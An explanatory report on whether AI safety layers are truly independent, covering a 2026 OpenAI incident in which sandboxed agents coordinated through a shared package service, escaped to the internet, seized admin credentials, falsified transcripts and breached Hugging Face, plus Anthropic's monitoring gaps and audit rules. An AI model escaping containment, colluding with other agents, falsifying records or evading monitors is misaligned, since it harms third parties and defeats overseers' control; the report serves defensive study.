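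Suppose the agent handles 200 refunds an hour, and 1 in 100 is fraudulent and costs $80. Letting everything through costs $160 an hour in fraud. If each delayed refund costs $1 in complaints and staff time, blocking everything costs $200 an hour, so failing open is slightly cheaper. But a fraudster who learns to crash the filter, perhaps with a very long email, could submit 100 false claims and take $8,000. Failing closed is safer for any layer an attacker can disable, even though it lets the attacker interrupt refunds.

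For the retailer, reasonable choices might be:

| Layer | Loses contact with | What it should do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | The language model | Hold messages and refunds for a person to check | Customers wait |
| Action monitor | The record of the agent's actions | Raise an alarm and pause refunds after a few minutes | Short network faults cause pauses |
| Network limit | The central list of permitted computers | Keep using the last list and permit nothing new | A recently banned address stays open |
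| Log with shut-off | Incoming records | Stop renewing the payments system's pass | Refunds stop |

Some organisations can't choose to fail closed. A hospital that uses AI to warn of dangerous drug combinations shouldn't lock its medicine cabinets when the AI is unavailable. It needs another way to check for dangerous combinations, such as asking a pharmacist.

### Monitoring from a second provider

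Google's outage in June 2025 is a good argument for running at least one monitor on separate infrastructure. According to Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata republished in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), some customers lost their own monitoring because it also ran on Google Cloud. Google's status page was down too, so the first official notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. GitLab's *Incident Review* lists monitoring among the GitLab features affected because they used Google's storage.

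A monitor with a second provider keeps running if the first provider's login service fails or the first provider suspends the customer's account. But if the monitor has to log in to AWS to stop the agent, it can only raise an alarm when AWS logins fail. The retailer could instead have the second provider renew the payments system's pass, so that refunds stop if the payments system and the second provider lose contact.

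The direct expense can be small. If the agent produces 10 gigabytes of records a day and sending them out costs nine cents a gigabyte, the transfer costs about $27 a month. Staff time costs far more, as it does with separate accounts, and here it includes learning another provider's system. The second provider also holds another copy of customers' data that an intruder could steal.

Large companies may find this easy to justify. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) cites a survey in which 57% of operators put the cost of their latest major outage above $100,000. It also cites an estimate from New Relic, which sells monitoring software, that the average high-impact outage costs $1.85 million an hour. Neither figure is much use for judging the losses of a retailer whose refunds are a few hours late. Such a retailer probably needs to move only the monitor and the shut-off.

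One provider may also depend on another. SiliconANGLE's *Identity and access management failure in Google Cloud* (2025) reported that Google's June 2025 outage disrupted parts of Cloudflare. A company that relied on both could have lost services from each. Haranas reports that a Microsoft outage in November 2026 affected OpenAI and Anthropic, but does not say whether it affected their models or only their office software. Using a second company's data centre in the same city also does not protect against physical damage. In March 2026, drone strikes damaged several AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

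Office software is an easily overlooked dependency. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) on the November outage lists Teams, the security product Defender and the device manager Intune among the services that failed along with email. A monitor on Google Cloud could have detected a problem that day and emailed a warning that nobody could open. The retailer's monitor should also send alarms by text message or phone call, and a small program in the first account should raise its own alarm if the monitor stops reporting.

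## One shared service behind many sandboxes: OpenAI and Hugging Face in 2026

On 27 June 2026, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alarm about AI agents in a test, and the staff on call let the test continue. Two weeks later, agents in OpenAI's tests broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but they all installed software through one internal service, which gave them a way around both restrictions. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the fullest account.

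### How the tests were set up

OpenAI ran its agents in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes, creating separate ones for each training or evaluation run. The evaluation at the centre of the incident, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may be impossible.

Agents often need extra software for their work. OpenAI didn't want sandboxes to download it from public sites, so it ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. The service fetched software from the internet and passed it to the sandboxes. This reduced direct connections to the outside and made downloads more reliable. But the service had the internet access the sandboxes lacked, and many sandboxes used the same login for it.

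Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned during six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. As they understand it, JFrog didn't design the service to keep users' activity separate. Agents could see what others were installing and could leave messages using only the ordinary permission to install software.

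### Which safeguards were running

OpenAI turned off its safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests and answers, to measure the models' full abilities. It also left out the standing instructions its products use to discourage harmful actions, and the second model they use to review risky actions before they happen. Reasoning monitors, which search a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour, covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not these evaluations.

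The last column is inferred from OpenAI's description.

| Layer | State during the tests | Connection to the package service |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifiers | Off, to measure full ability | None |
| Product instructions and review of risky actions | Not in use | None |
| Reasoning monitors | Not running on these tests | None |
| Sandbox | On | Had an opening to the service |
| Limits on outgoing connections | On | The service could connect to places the sandboxes could not |
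| Separation between agents | Intended | All the agents shared the service |
| Security monitoring | On | Agents who took over the service could reach some of its credentials |

All the layers unrelated to the package service were off or missing. OpenAI had a good reason to turn off the classifiers, since they would have interfered with the measurement. That reason doesn't apply to a reasoning monitor, which can watch a test without changing its result. OpenAI says it had concentrated this monitoring on internal coding. The computing power required may have contributed, since the company says it now uses much more for the monitoring.

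### How the service connected the agents

On 8 May, an agent was given a training task that required files from the internet, which it could not reach. It tried to get them through the package service, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating what OpenAI calls a message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through the service, partly by using information from the board.

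In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the service. They used it so heavily that it stopped working on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the message board, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the route to administrator rights. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. On 8 July, agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board that needed no login. The agents still shared the service, so removing the shared login had not separated them.

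The next day, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's limits on outgoing connections blocked the attempt, so the agent went out through the package service instead.

By 13 July, according to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Sharing discoveries matters a great deal when a sandbox has several layers. Suppose there are two independent layers, and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way past either one. If the agents can't communicate, one agent has to find both gaps. The chance that any of 1,200 agents does so is about

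1,200 × 0.001² = 0.0012, or 0.12%.

If they can communicate, one agent can find the first gap and another the second. The chance that at least one of them finds a given gap is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70,

so the chance that they find both is about 0.70 × 0.70, or 49%. That is some 400 times higher, even though neither layer has become weaker. The real effect would be smaller, because copies of one model tend to try the same things. But the example explains why separation between agents is a safety layer in its own right.

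The message board also weakened the agents' own restraint. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the post as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, but this didn't stop the others.

### Four warnings

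| Date | Who noticed | What they found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not learn its significance |
| 27 June | Security responders, after an alarm | Agents scanning the network and using the service as a message board and a way through the network | On-call staff let the run continue |
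| 5 July | Incident responders, after the service failed | An unauthorised administrator-level takeover of the service | They rebuilt the service, and evaluations resumed two days later |
| 19 July | Security staff, after an alarm | Unusual use of the service's cloud identities | They stopped the runs and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI writes that the message board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders of the response on 5 July, but security responders had identified the board eight days earlier. The information was therefore lost within incident response as well as between research and security. OpenAI's blog post mentions the late May observation but not the 27 June alarm, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats as one of the main missed warnings.

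OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. A test of hacking ability produces suspicious activity by design, so the staff may have thought the agents were just doing their task. Such an alarm is hard to judge without knowing exactly which systems the test allows the agents to access.

*Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) offers a broader explanation. A researcher reading a transcript could see odd model behaviour, a security tool could register suspicious use of credentials, and an infrastructure operator could notice a failing service. Each of these observations suggested a different response. On 5 July the responders treated the problem as a compromised service, so they closed the flaw and restarted the service. If they had known that agents were passing discoveries to each other, they would have had more reason to expect another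 way in.

The fourth warning, an alarm at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, led to action, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37, five and a half hours later. By 14:43, agents had already read hundreds of stored secrets.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They reported the credentials to Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own incident. More than eight days had passed since the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face.

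OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but wrote "should have" in the blog post it published the same day.

### What the agents reached on 19 July

On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI. They also obtained credentials for the store of passwords and keys, the service that manages cloud identities and permissions, and the deployment pipeline for the sandbox environment. A single compromise therefore affected the cloud account, the pipeline and the administrators' powers.

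The agents used these credentials to create network equipment that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. These actions were separate from the ones that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents released software through the pipeline, and it says the incident didn't affect customers' data or its products.

The agents read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't specify what those credentials allowed. The tool had already raised its alarm by then, but an intruder who obtained such credentials earlier might have interfered with the sensors. A monitor's credentials should therefore be kept in a store that nothing in the monitored environment can read.

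The package service also connected runs at different times. On 19 July, agents using another model found material that earlier agents had left in the service's storage and used it to regain administrator rights. A fresh sandbox for each run offers little protection if a shared service keeps what previous runs left behind. In a separate attempt, agents replaced a trusted file in the service's storage with their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any other run used the replacement, but a service that supplies software to every sandbox could spread a tampered file to all of them.

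Someone checking for similar weaknesses could ask four questions about each service that two sandboxes can both reach:

- Can one sandbox leave something there that another can read?
- Can the service connect to anything the sandboxes cannot?
- Does its login work anywhere else?
- What does it keep after a run ends?

For example, if the invented retailer runs several copies of its refund agent and each can add notes to an order in the database, the copies can exchange messages through those notes. The network limit doesn't stop this, because the agents need the database for their work. The retailer could restrict the notes to a fixed set of codes, which would leave much less room for messages but also prevent an agent from explaining an unusual case to the staff.

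### Controls "independent of one another"

OpenAI concludes that the security controls that prevent, detect and limit an attack must be "independent of one another". A group of agents would then have to get past all of them. It also warns that agents may attack the controls themselves and that ordinary changes can open new gaps, so it plans to have its own models test the defences continuously.

The company removed Artifactory from this research environment and announced further changes:

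- high-risk code runs in stronger sandboxes, with two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure;
- technical controls prevent a run or a compromised service from changing its own network limits;
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach;
- additional sensors on the host machines look for unusual behaviour;
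- reasoning monitors must cover all training and evaluation runs that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved.

Removing the service is the most convincing of these changes, because it eliminates the connection the agents used. The two network layers offer less protection if one cluster administrator controls both, because agents that gain that administrator's powers, as they did on 19 July, can remove both at once. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the layers have separate administrators, credentials and pipelines. An intruder who fully controls a machine may also be able to deceive or stop its host sensors. A monitor on separate hardware, such as NVIDIA's, would be harder to stop.

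Adding these protections after the incident delayed training at OpenAI. The company paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in late August. Before the incident, OpenAI had balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. Its researchers needed agents that could install software, and a shared service was a convenient way to provide it.

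As a cheaper alternative for some tests, researchers could install a fixed collection of approved software in each sandbox before the run starts. The agents would then need no package service, but researchers would have to predict what each task requires, and agents would fail some tasks because a program was missing. OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings more when expected tools were unavailable, so the collection would have to be fairly complete.

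### An estimate made in hindsight

OpenAI also estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have caught the initial activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents often described their plans openly. But OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring methods for the retrospective review, and a monitor usually does better on an incident its designers have studied than on a new one.

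OpenAI hasn't published how often the monitors raise false alarms. If 1 in every 1,000 runs raised one, 20,000 runs would give responders 20 false alarms to investigate. At 1 in 100 they would have 200, which would take 100 hours at half an hour each. The rate could easily be high in a hacking test, where much of the legitimate activity looks suspicious.

The monitors also depend on a record that agents may try to falsify. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of them. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the records its monitors ultimately see. Both can be true if the record has several copies, but a monitor needs one that the agent can't change.

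An earlier alarm would also have needed a better response than the one on 27 June. Under OpenAI's new rule, responders who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

### Central tools can create new dependencies

Two other parts of OpenAI's plan make its research environments more alike. OpenAI wants all of them to have a common baseline of monitoring for identities, networks and control planes. It is also developing company-wide tools that can stop every evaluation of a given type.

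The case for both is strong. A common record might have connected the alarm of 27 June with the outage a week later. OpenAI did not completely block new ExploitGym runs until 20 July, and did not report until 23 July that it had shut down all work with the internal model's family. On 29 July it found another version of the model still in use.

But a common baseline can leave the same gap in every environment. If sensors on every machine receive the same faulty update, they can all fail together, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. A company-wide shut-off needs power over every environment, so an intruder who controls it might be able to exempt a run, or stop the monitors along with the agents if the same tool controls both. OpenAI plans to select which runs to stop by type, agent or task, so a mislabelled run could keep going.

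The technical report calls in general terms for extra protection against attacks on the controls, but OpenAI hasn't explained who will manage the new tools or what else they will depend on.

One way to keep much of the speed is to centralise the records and the power to stop runs, while leaving each environment with its own shut-off. The central system would receive copies of the records but could not alter the originals, and it could stop a run but not restart one or loosen its limits. Its login credentials would be kept out of any secret store that the research environments can reach. The local shut-off would work without the central system or its login service, and drills would test the central system and the local shut-off, each with the other switched off.

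### Who decides on a restart

Singh doubts that more monitoring alone will solve the problem. More agents produce more records, and extra reviewers help only if someone combines their findings into a judgment about the whole evaluation. He compares the July restart to the decisions that preceded the Challenger space shuttle disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that a series of decisions to proceed had made further problems seem acceptable. Singh recommends that a safety team assess the findings of research and security staff before work resumes, and that it be able to withhold approval even after engineers have repaired the faulty service.

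This would address the mistake of 5 July more directly than adding another sensor would. But a team with that power can hold up harmless work, and it may not understand each environment as well as the people who run it. The team also needs to be independent of those under pressure to finish the evaluation. OpenAI promises clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it, but it hasn't said which team will decide.

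Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, criticises the monitoring as inadequate and notes that OpenAI left out the prompt it gave the agents. Outsiders have little other evidence for judging the response. The agreed scope of Wijk and colleagues' work excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its key findings, but that isn't a published assessment of whether the new layers are independent.

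OpenAI considers the incident a failure of the models' alignment as well as of security. In preliminary experiments, its product instructions and software could make models more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers also think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. Better-behaved models would try to breach each layer less often. But copies of a model share its training, so a situation that misleads one may mislead many others, and containment still has to work when that happens.

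### The shared credential at Hugging Face

Hugging Face had divided its systems into several clusters, but according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, a misconfigured internal connector used one shared credential with full administrator rights, which gave the agents control of all the clusters within a second. OpenAI gives a narrower account, confirming that agents gained administrator-level access to one cluster through the connector and started a program with high privileges in another.

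skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces the company's own assessment. Hugging Face considered the individual weaknesses familiar, among them overly broad access and long-lived credentials, and its priorities now include narrower trust boundaries and short-lived credentials. A short lifetime would help against the reuse of old credentials. It would do little against an intruder who needs only a second, so each cluster also needs its own credential.

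The attack took place mostly over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company has since changed its alarms so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

Hugging Face's investigation also depended at first on commercial AI providers. Their safety filters blocked staff's requests to analyse the agents' commands because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used an open model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. SANS, a security training organisation, relays Rob T. Lee's advice to vet such a model and have it ready before an incident. An organisation that does this has to maintain the model and the computers it runs on, and should keep both where an intruder in its main systems can't reach them.

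## What AI developers disclose and what the rules require

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI concluded that its security controls must be independent of one another. Outsiders can't test this directly, for example by suspending a developer's cloud account to see which safeguards stop. They have to rely on what the company publishes, what its invited reviewers report and what the law requires it to disclose.

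### Anthropic's account of its monitoring

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, contains one of the most detailed public descriptions of a developer's safety layers. The 186-page report covers the period up to 15 July. One appendix explains how Anthropic monitors the AI agents its own staff use.

Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes much of that appendix. Two of Anthropic's models do most of the monitoring. Claude Opus 4.6 reads what agents write, and Claude Opus 4.8 reads a sample of their instructions as well. A second stage filters out common false alarms, and researchers then read about 50 of the most worrying cases a week. Opus 4.8 also reviews changes to the company's code, so an agent whose code misleads it during review may also mislead it during monitoring. Outsiders can see this shared dependency only because Anthropic named the models.

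The monitors also miss a lot of traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, reports that Opus 4.8 reads 25% of potentially harmful actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of most other traffic in which a model uses tools. At 0.2%, the chance that it reads at least one of 100 separately sampled messages is about 18% (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). According to the post, the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

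Anthropic says the people who read the alarms are AI control researchers, who study how to keep untrusted AI systems in check. ai.rud.is and Mowshowitz both went through the report at length, but neither mentions a list of the people or programs that can change the monitors, or whether the monitors and the blocking controls have separate accounts, pipelines or logins. Anthropic admits that its setup has "some simple ways to disable monitoring", which it describes only in the private version of the report.

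AI agents may belong on such a list too. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that the company's engineers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. An agent with that access can disable any monitor that depends on the service.

The report is more specific about model weights, the files that contain a trained model. It lists ten controls, including hardware security keys, divided networks and a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. But Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. If every set of six is equally likely, the chance that neither of two particular controls has a redacted caveat is 4/10 × 3/9, or about 13%.

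### Agents that nobody was monitoring

The report also describes safeguards that failed. In one case, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic wasn't logging this employee's use of AI, and the automatic monitors didn't cover it. Old instructions caused the agent to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and nobody was monitoring those either. Staff found out when one of them deleted a large number of other jobs.

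Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The log, the monitor and the permission checks were all missing. The lack of a log and the lack of monitoring probably had the same cause, because a monitor that works from logs can't examine unlogged activity. The old instructions removed the permission checks, and the agents that did the damage inherited all three gaps.

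Anthropic says it now has blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. On 31 August, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents and was building controls to stop employees from "accidentally" running agents with weaker safeguards. Who can change those controls determines whether they would also stop an employee who does this deliberately, or an intruder with that employee's login.

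In a second case, a single setting disabled two layers. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological-weapons requests did not run on conversations with about 50,000 contractors who were rating its models. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) traces this to a setting meant for internal testing, which also turned off the record of what the filters would have caught. About 133 million exchanges went unfiltered. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept. Of those it flagged, 62 weren't deliberate tests, and it found no concerning misuse among them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company now considers it more likely that it has similar problems it doesn't know about.

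An outsider can learn more about independence from these two failures than from the description of the monitors. A diagram of Anthropic's systems could have shown the filter and its log as separate boxes and omitted the setting that controlled both. Other developers may have had comparable failures without publishing them, so Anthropic's disclosures don't show that its layers are worse than theirs.

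### METR's reviews

METR, whose staff helped investigate the OpenAI incident, reviewed the report's section on misaligned models in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

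This is weak evidence that the safety layers work. If the risk is low mainly because the models can't yet do much harm, a more capable model could raise it without anyone weakening a safeguard. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led it to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even careful readers of the public version, which was unusually open, therefore probably overestimated the monitoring.

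Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could examine Anthropic's argument but not its accounts or login systems. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes.

Anthropic addressed one of these limits five days before the review appeared, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so outside evaluators should see the evidence and publish their conclusions. The extension of monitoring announced in August may have corrected some of the weaknesses METR had in mind, but it came after the period the report covers.

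Despite METR's greater access, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers which of them depended on redacted evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR again agreed that the risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

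Reviewers with access to the underlying data can find errors that a reader of the finished report would miss. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still accepted the report's conclusion, mainly because of evidence from outside the report.

In a letter to Anthropic published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress complain that the company withheld information about tests in which its models reached real systems on the internet. Anthropic says the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. The company began checking its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. That disclosure, rather than Anthropic's own monitoring, apparently led to the discovery, which is a good argument for publishing failures quickly.

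### What the other developers publish

The main source covering several companies is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assesses the risk that AI agents inside these companies could start running without permission, but does not audit whether the companies' safety layers share administrators or pipelines.

The other three developers each published a safety framework in 2025. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to layered security, restricted access and independent security audits. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets its security goals using levels defined by the research organisation RAND. In its Frontier AI Framework, Meta promises to restrict its most dangerous models to a small group of experts and to protect those models as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable.

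None of the three frameworks discloses who administers the monitors, whether the same people can switch off the other safeguards, or what happens when a shared login system fails. OpenAI has since published more about its package service and its planned network layers, but has not said who will control them.

The gap is partly due to how companies state their safety claims. Cotra, who helped investigate the OpenAI incident, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that an outsider could verify. For example, one counterexample would refute "No login can disable both the monitor and the shut-off", while "We use multiple layers of protection" is hard to disprove.

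### What the laws and pledges require

The table lists the provisions that come closest to requiring separate safety layers.

| Rule | Status | Closest provision |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must describe their "internal governance practices" and how they manage the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms" |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
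| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Large developers must have an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act | Signatories must secure their models against outsiders and "insider threats" |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Companies pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators |

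None of these provisions requires a developer to give two safety layers different accounts, pipelines or administrators. Nor do they include anything like the nuclear rule, which an inspector can check with a tape measure. A company could comply with SB 53 by describing a monitor and a shut-off, even if the same administrator controls both.

SB 53 still requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that promised in its framework to keep the monitor's administrators separate would have to do so. But this also gives companies a reason to promise little. Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its older and more ambitious safety policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that the compliance framework contains "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario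 Amodei, defends the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is a reasonable argument against committing to specific tools, which change every few months, but a weaker one against committing to keep the monitor's administrators separate.

The EU code has the same limitation, though it covers security in more detail. It counts sabotage by a model as an insider threat, so a signatory has to consider what its own agents could do. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

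The Illinois law may have more effect, because outside auditors will examine each large developer every year. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require such audits. However, the law requires independence only of the auditors, not of the safety layers. If auditors mainly check whether a company follows its own framework, they may have no reason to check whether all its safety layers share an identity provider.

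The White House Accord could change this sooner. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start before they have a common standard to audit against. That standard could introduce separation with one sentence requiring that no person, program or login be able to disable both the monitoring of an AI system and the means of stopping it.

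### RAND's security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) is more specific than any of these rules, but it only makes recommendations. It defines five security levels by the attackers a developer should be able to resist, from amateurs at level 1 to top-priority operations by the most capable states at level 5. Level 3 covers criminal groups and insiders. RAND advises developers to keep the weights on a few closely controlled systems, give fewer people access, and invest in several layers of controls that "provide redundancy in case some controls fail".

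RAND's levels are a useful model for a standard because each specifies an attacker. A standard for independence could likewise require that someone who steals one administrator's login can't disable two layers. A higher level could require the same protection against someone who controls the whole identity provider. But RAND's levels address the theft of weights, so a company could protect its weights very well and still run its agents' monitor and shut-off from one account.

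Even the protection of weights depends on outside suppliers. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that teams at Amazon and Google could extract Claude's weights without much difficulty, though at great risk to their companies' business and reputation. The argument rests partly on inferences from Anthropic's advice to the industry, so it isn't proof, but the general point is sound. A list of the people who could stop a safety layer should include any cloud provider administrators able to do so, and developers' lists of employees leave them out.

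### What an auditor would need

An auditor would first need a dependency map, which shows what each layer needs to work, as the invented retailer's table does. The map should also include settings and exemptions, because these caused both of the Anthropic failures described above. For a company like Anthropic, that means listing every employee and every kind of traffic that the monitoring leaves out, with the reason for each exemption and the date someone last reviewed it.

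The auditor also needs the administrator lists to run the overlap test that revealed Erik's power at the retailer. These lists should come from the access systems' records, not from managers' memories.

Maps and lists can be wrong, so the auditor also needs test results. The developer switches off one shared part at a time, such as the identity provider, and records which layers stop, whether an alarm goes off and whether staff can still stop the agents. The retailer's table has seven dependencies, so it needs seven tests. Testing every pair would add 21 more, which is probably worth the effort only for the shut-off. Most tests should run on a copy of the live system, but a few should run on the live system itself because it may have an old exemption that the copy lacks.

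The auditor should choose which part to fail and when. A company that knows a week ahead which login system will fail can prepare for that test without fixing the safety layers' dependence on that system.

The developer also has to keep checking that each layer still works. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends regularly sending a known bad input through each filter and treating the filter as broken if the input gets past. Sending such an input through the contractors' system would have revealed the missing biological filter on the first day. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, Anthropic has adopted a similar check for one risk, and its outside testing partners must now verify before every evaluation that the test is isolated.

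Frequent checks matter even for layers that share nothing. Suppose two independent layers each work for ten years on average before breaking. If staff repair every fault within a day, both layers are down together about one 13-millionth of the time. If every fault goes unnoticed for eleven months, each layer is down 8.4% of the time and both are down together 0.7% of the time, which is nearly 100,000 times as much.

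A company with good access records could produce the administrator list in days. The tests are harder to run because they interrupt work, and a failed test on a live system can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. The auditor's login should be read-only, so that an intruder who steals it can't change the monitor. If that login goes through the developer's identity provider, whoever controls the provider may be able to decide what the auditor sees.

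### The argument for keeping the evidence secret

A published dependency map would show an intruder which login or account could be used to disable the most safety layers, and a list of administrators would show whom to target with fake login pages. A company that publishes a weakness before it can fix it may make its systems less safe.

Another reason for secrecy is that AI models learn from public text. Anthropic left the ways to disable its monitoring out of its public report to keep them out of search engines and training data. When it asked its models to guess the monitoring's most important weaknesses, they didn't mention these methods. Not knowing them would give some protection if a model wanted to evade the monitors.

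Secrecy is fragile, however. An agent that works on the company's code may come across the information in an internal document, and agents that can leave each other messages, as OpenAI's did, need to find it only once. Staff who leave take the knowledge with them. Secrecy can give a developer time to repair a shared dependency, but anyone who finds the dependency before then can still exploit it.

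Companies also withhold information for reasons that have little to do with protecting a monitor from attack. Anthropic described its redactions from METR's November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which may be a legitimate aim, and arguably a safety one. Readers can't weigh such reasons if they don't know what kind of information is missing. In its February risk report, for example, Anthropic redacted one appendix completely, including its title.

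Developers could resolve much of the conflict between disclosure and security by giving the auditor full access and publishing only the results. A developer could publish how many people and programs can disable both its monitor and its shut-off, when it last tested each shared part, and how many layers stopped working in that test. If it reported that three people can disable both and that two layers stopped in an October test, customers could learn that the layers weren't independent without the report giving an intruder much help. The developer could delay publication until it had repaired the fault, up to a fixed deadline.

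SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. They must keep the full text for five years. After an accident, an investigator could use it to find out whether the company had known that its safety layers shared a dependency.
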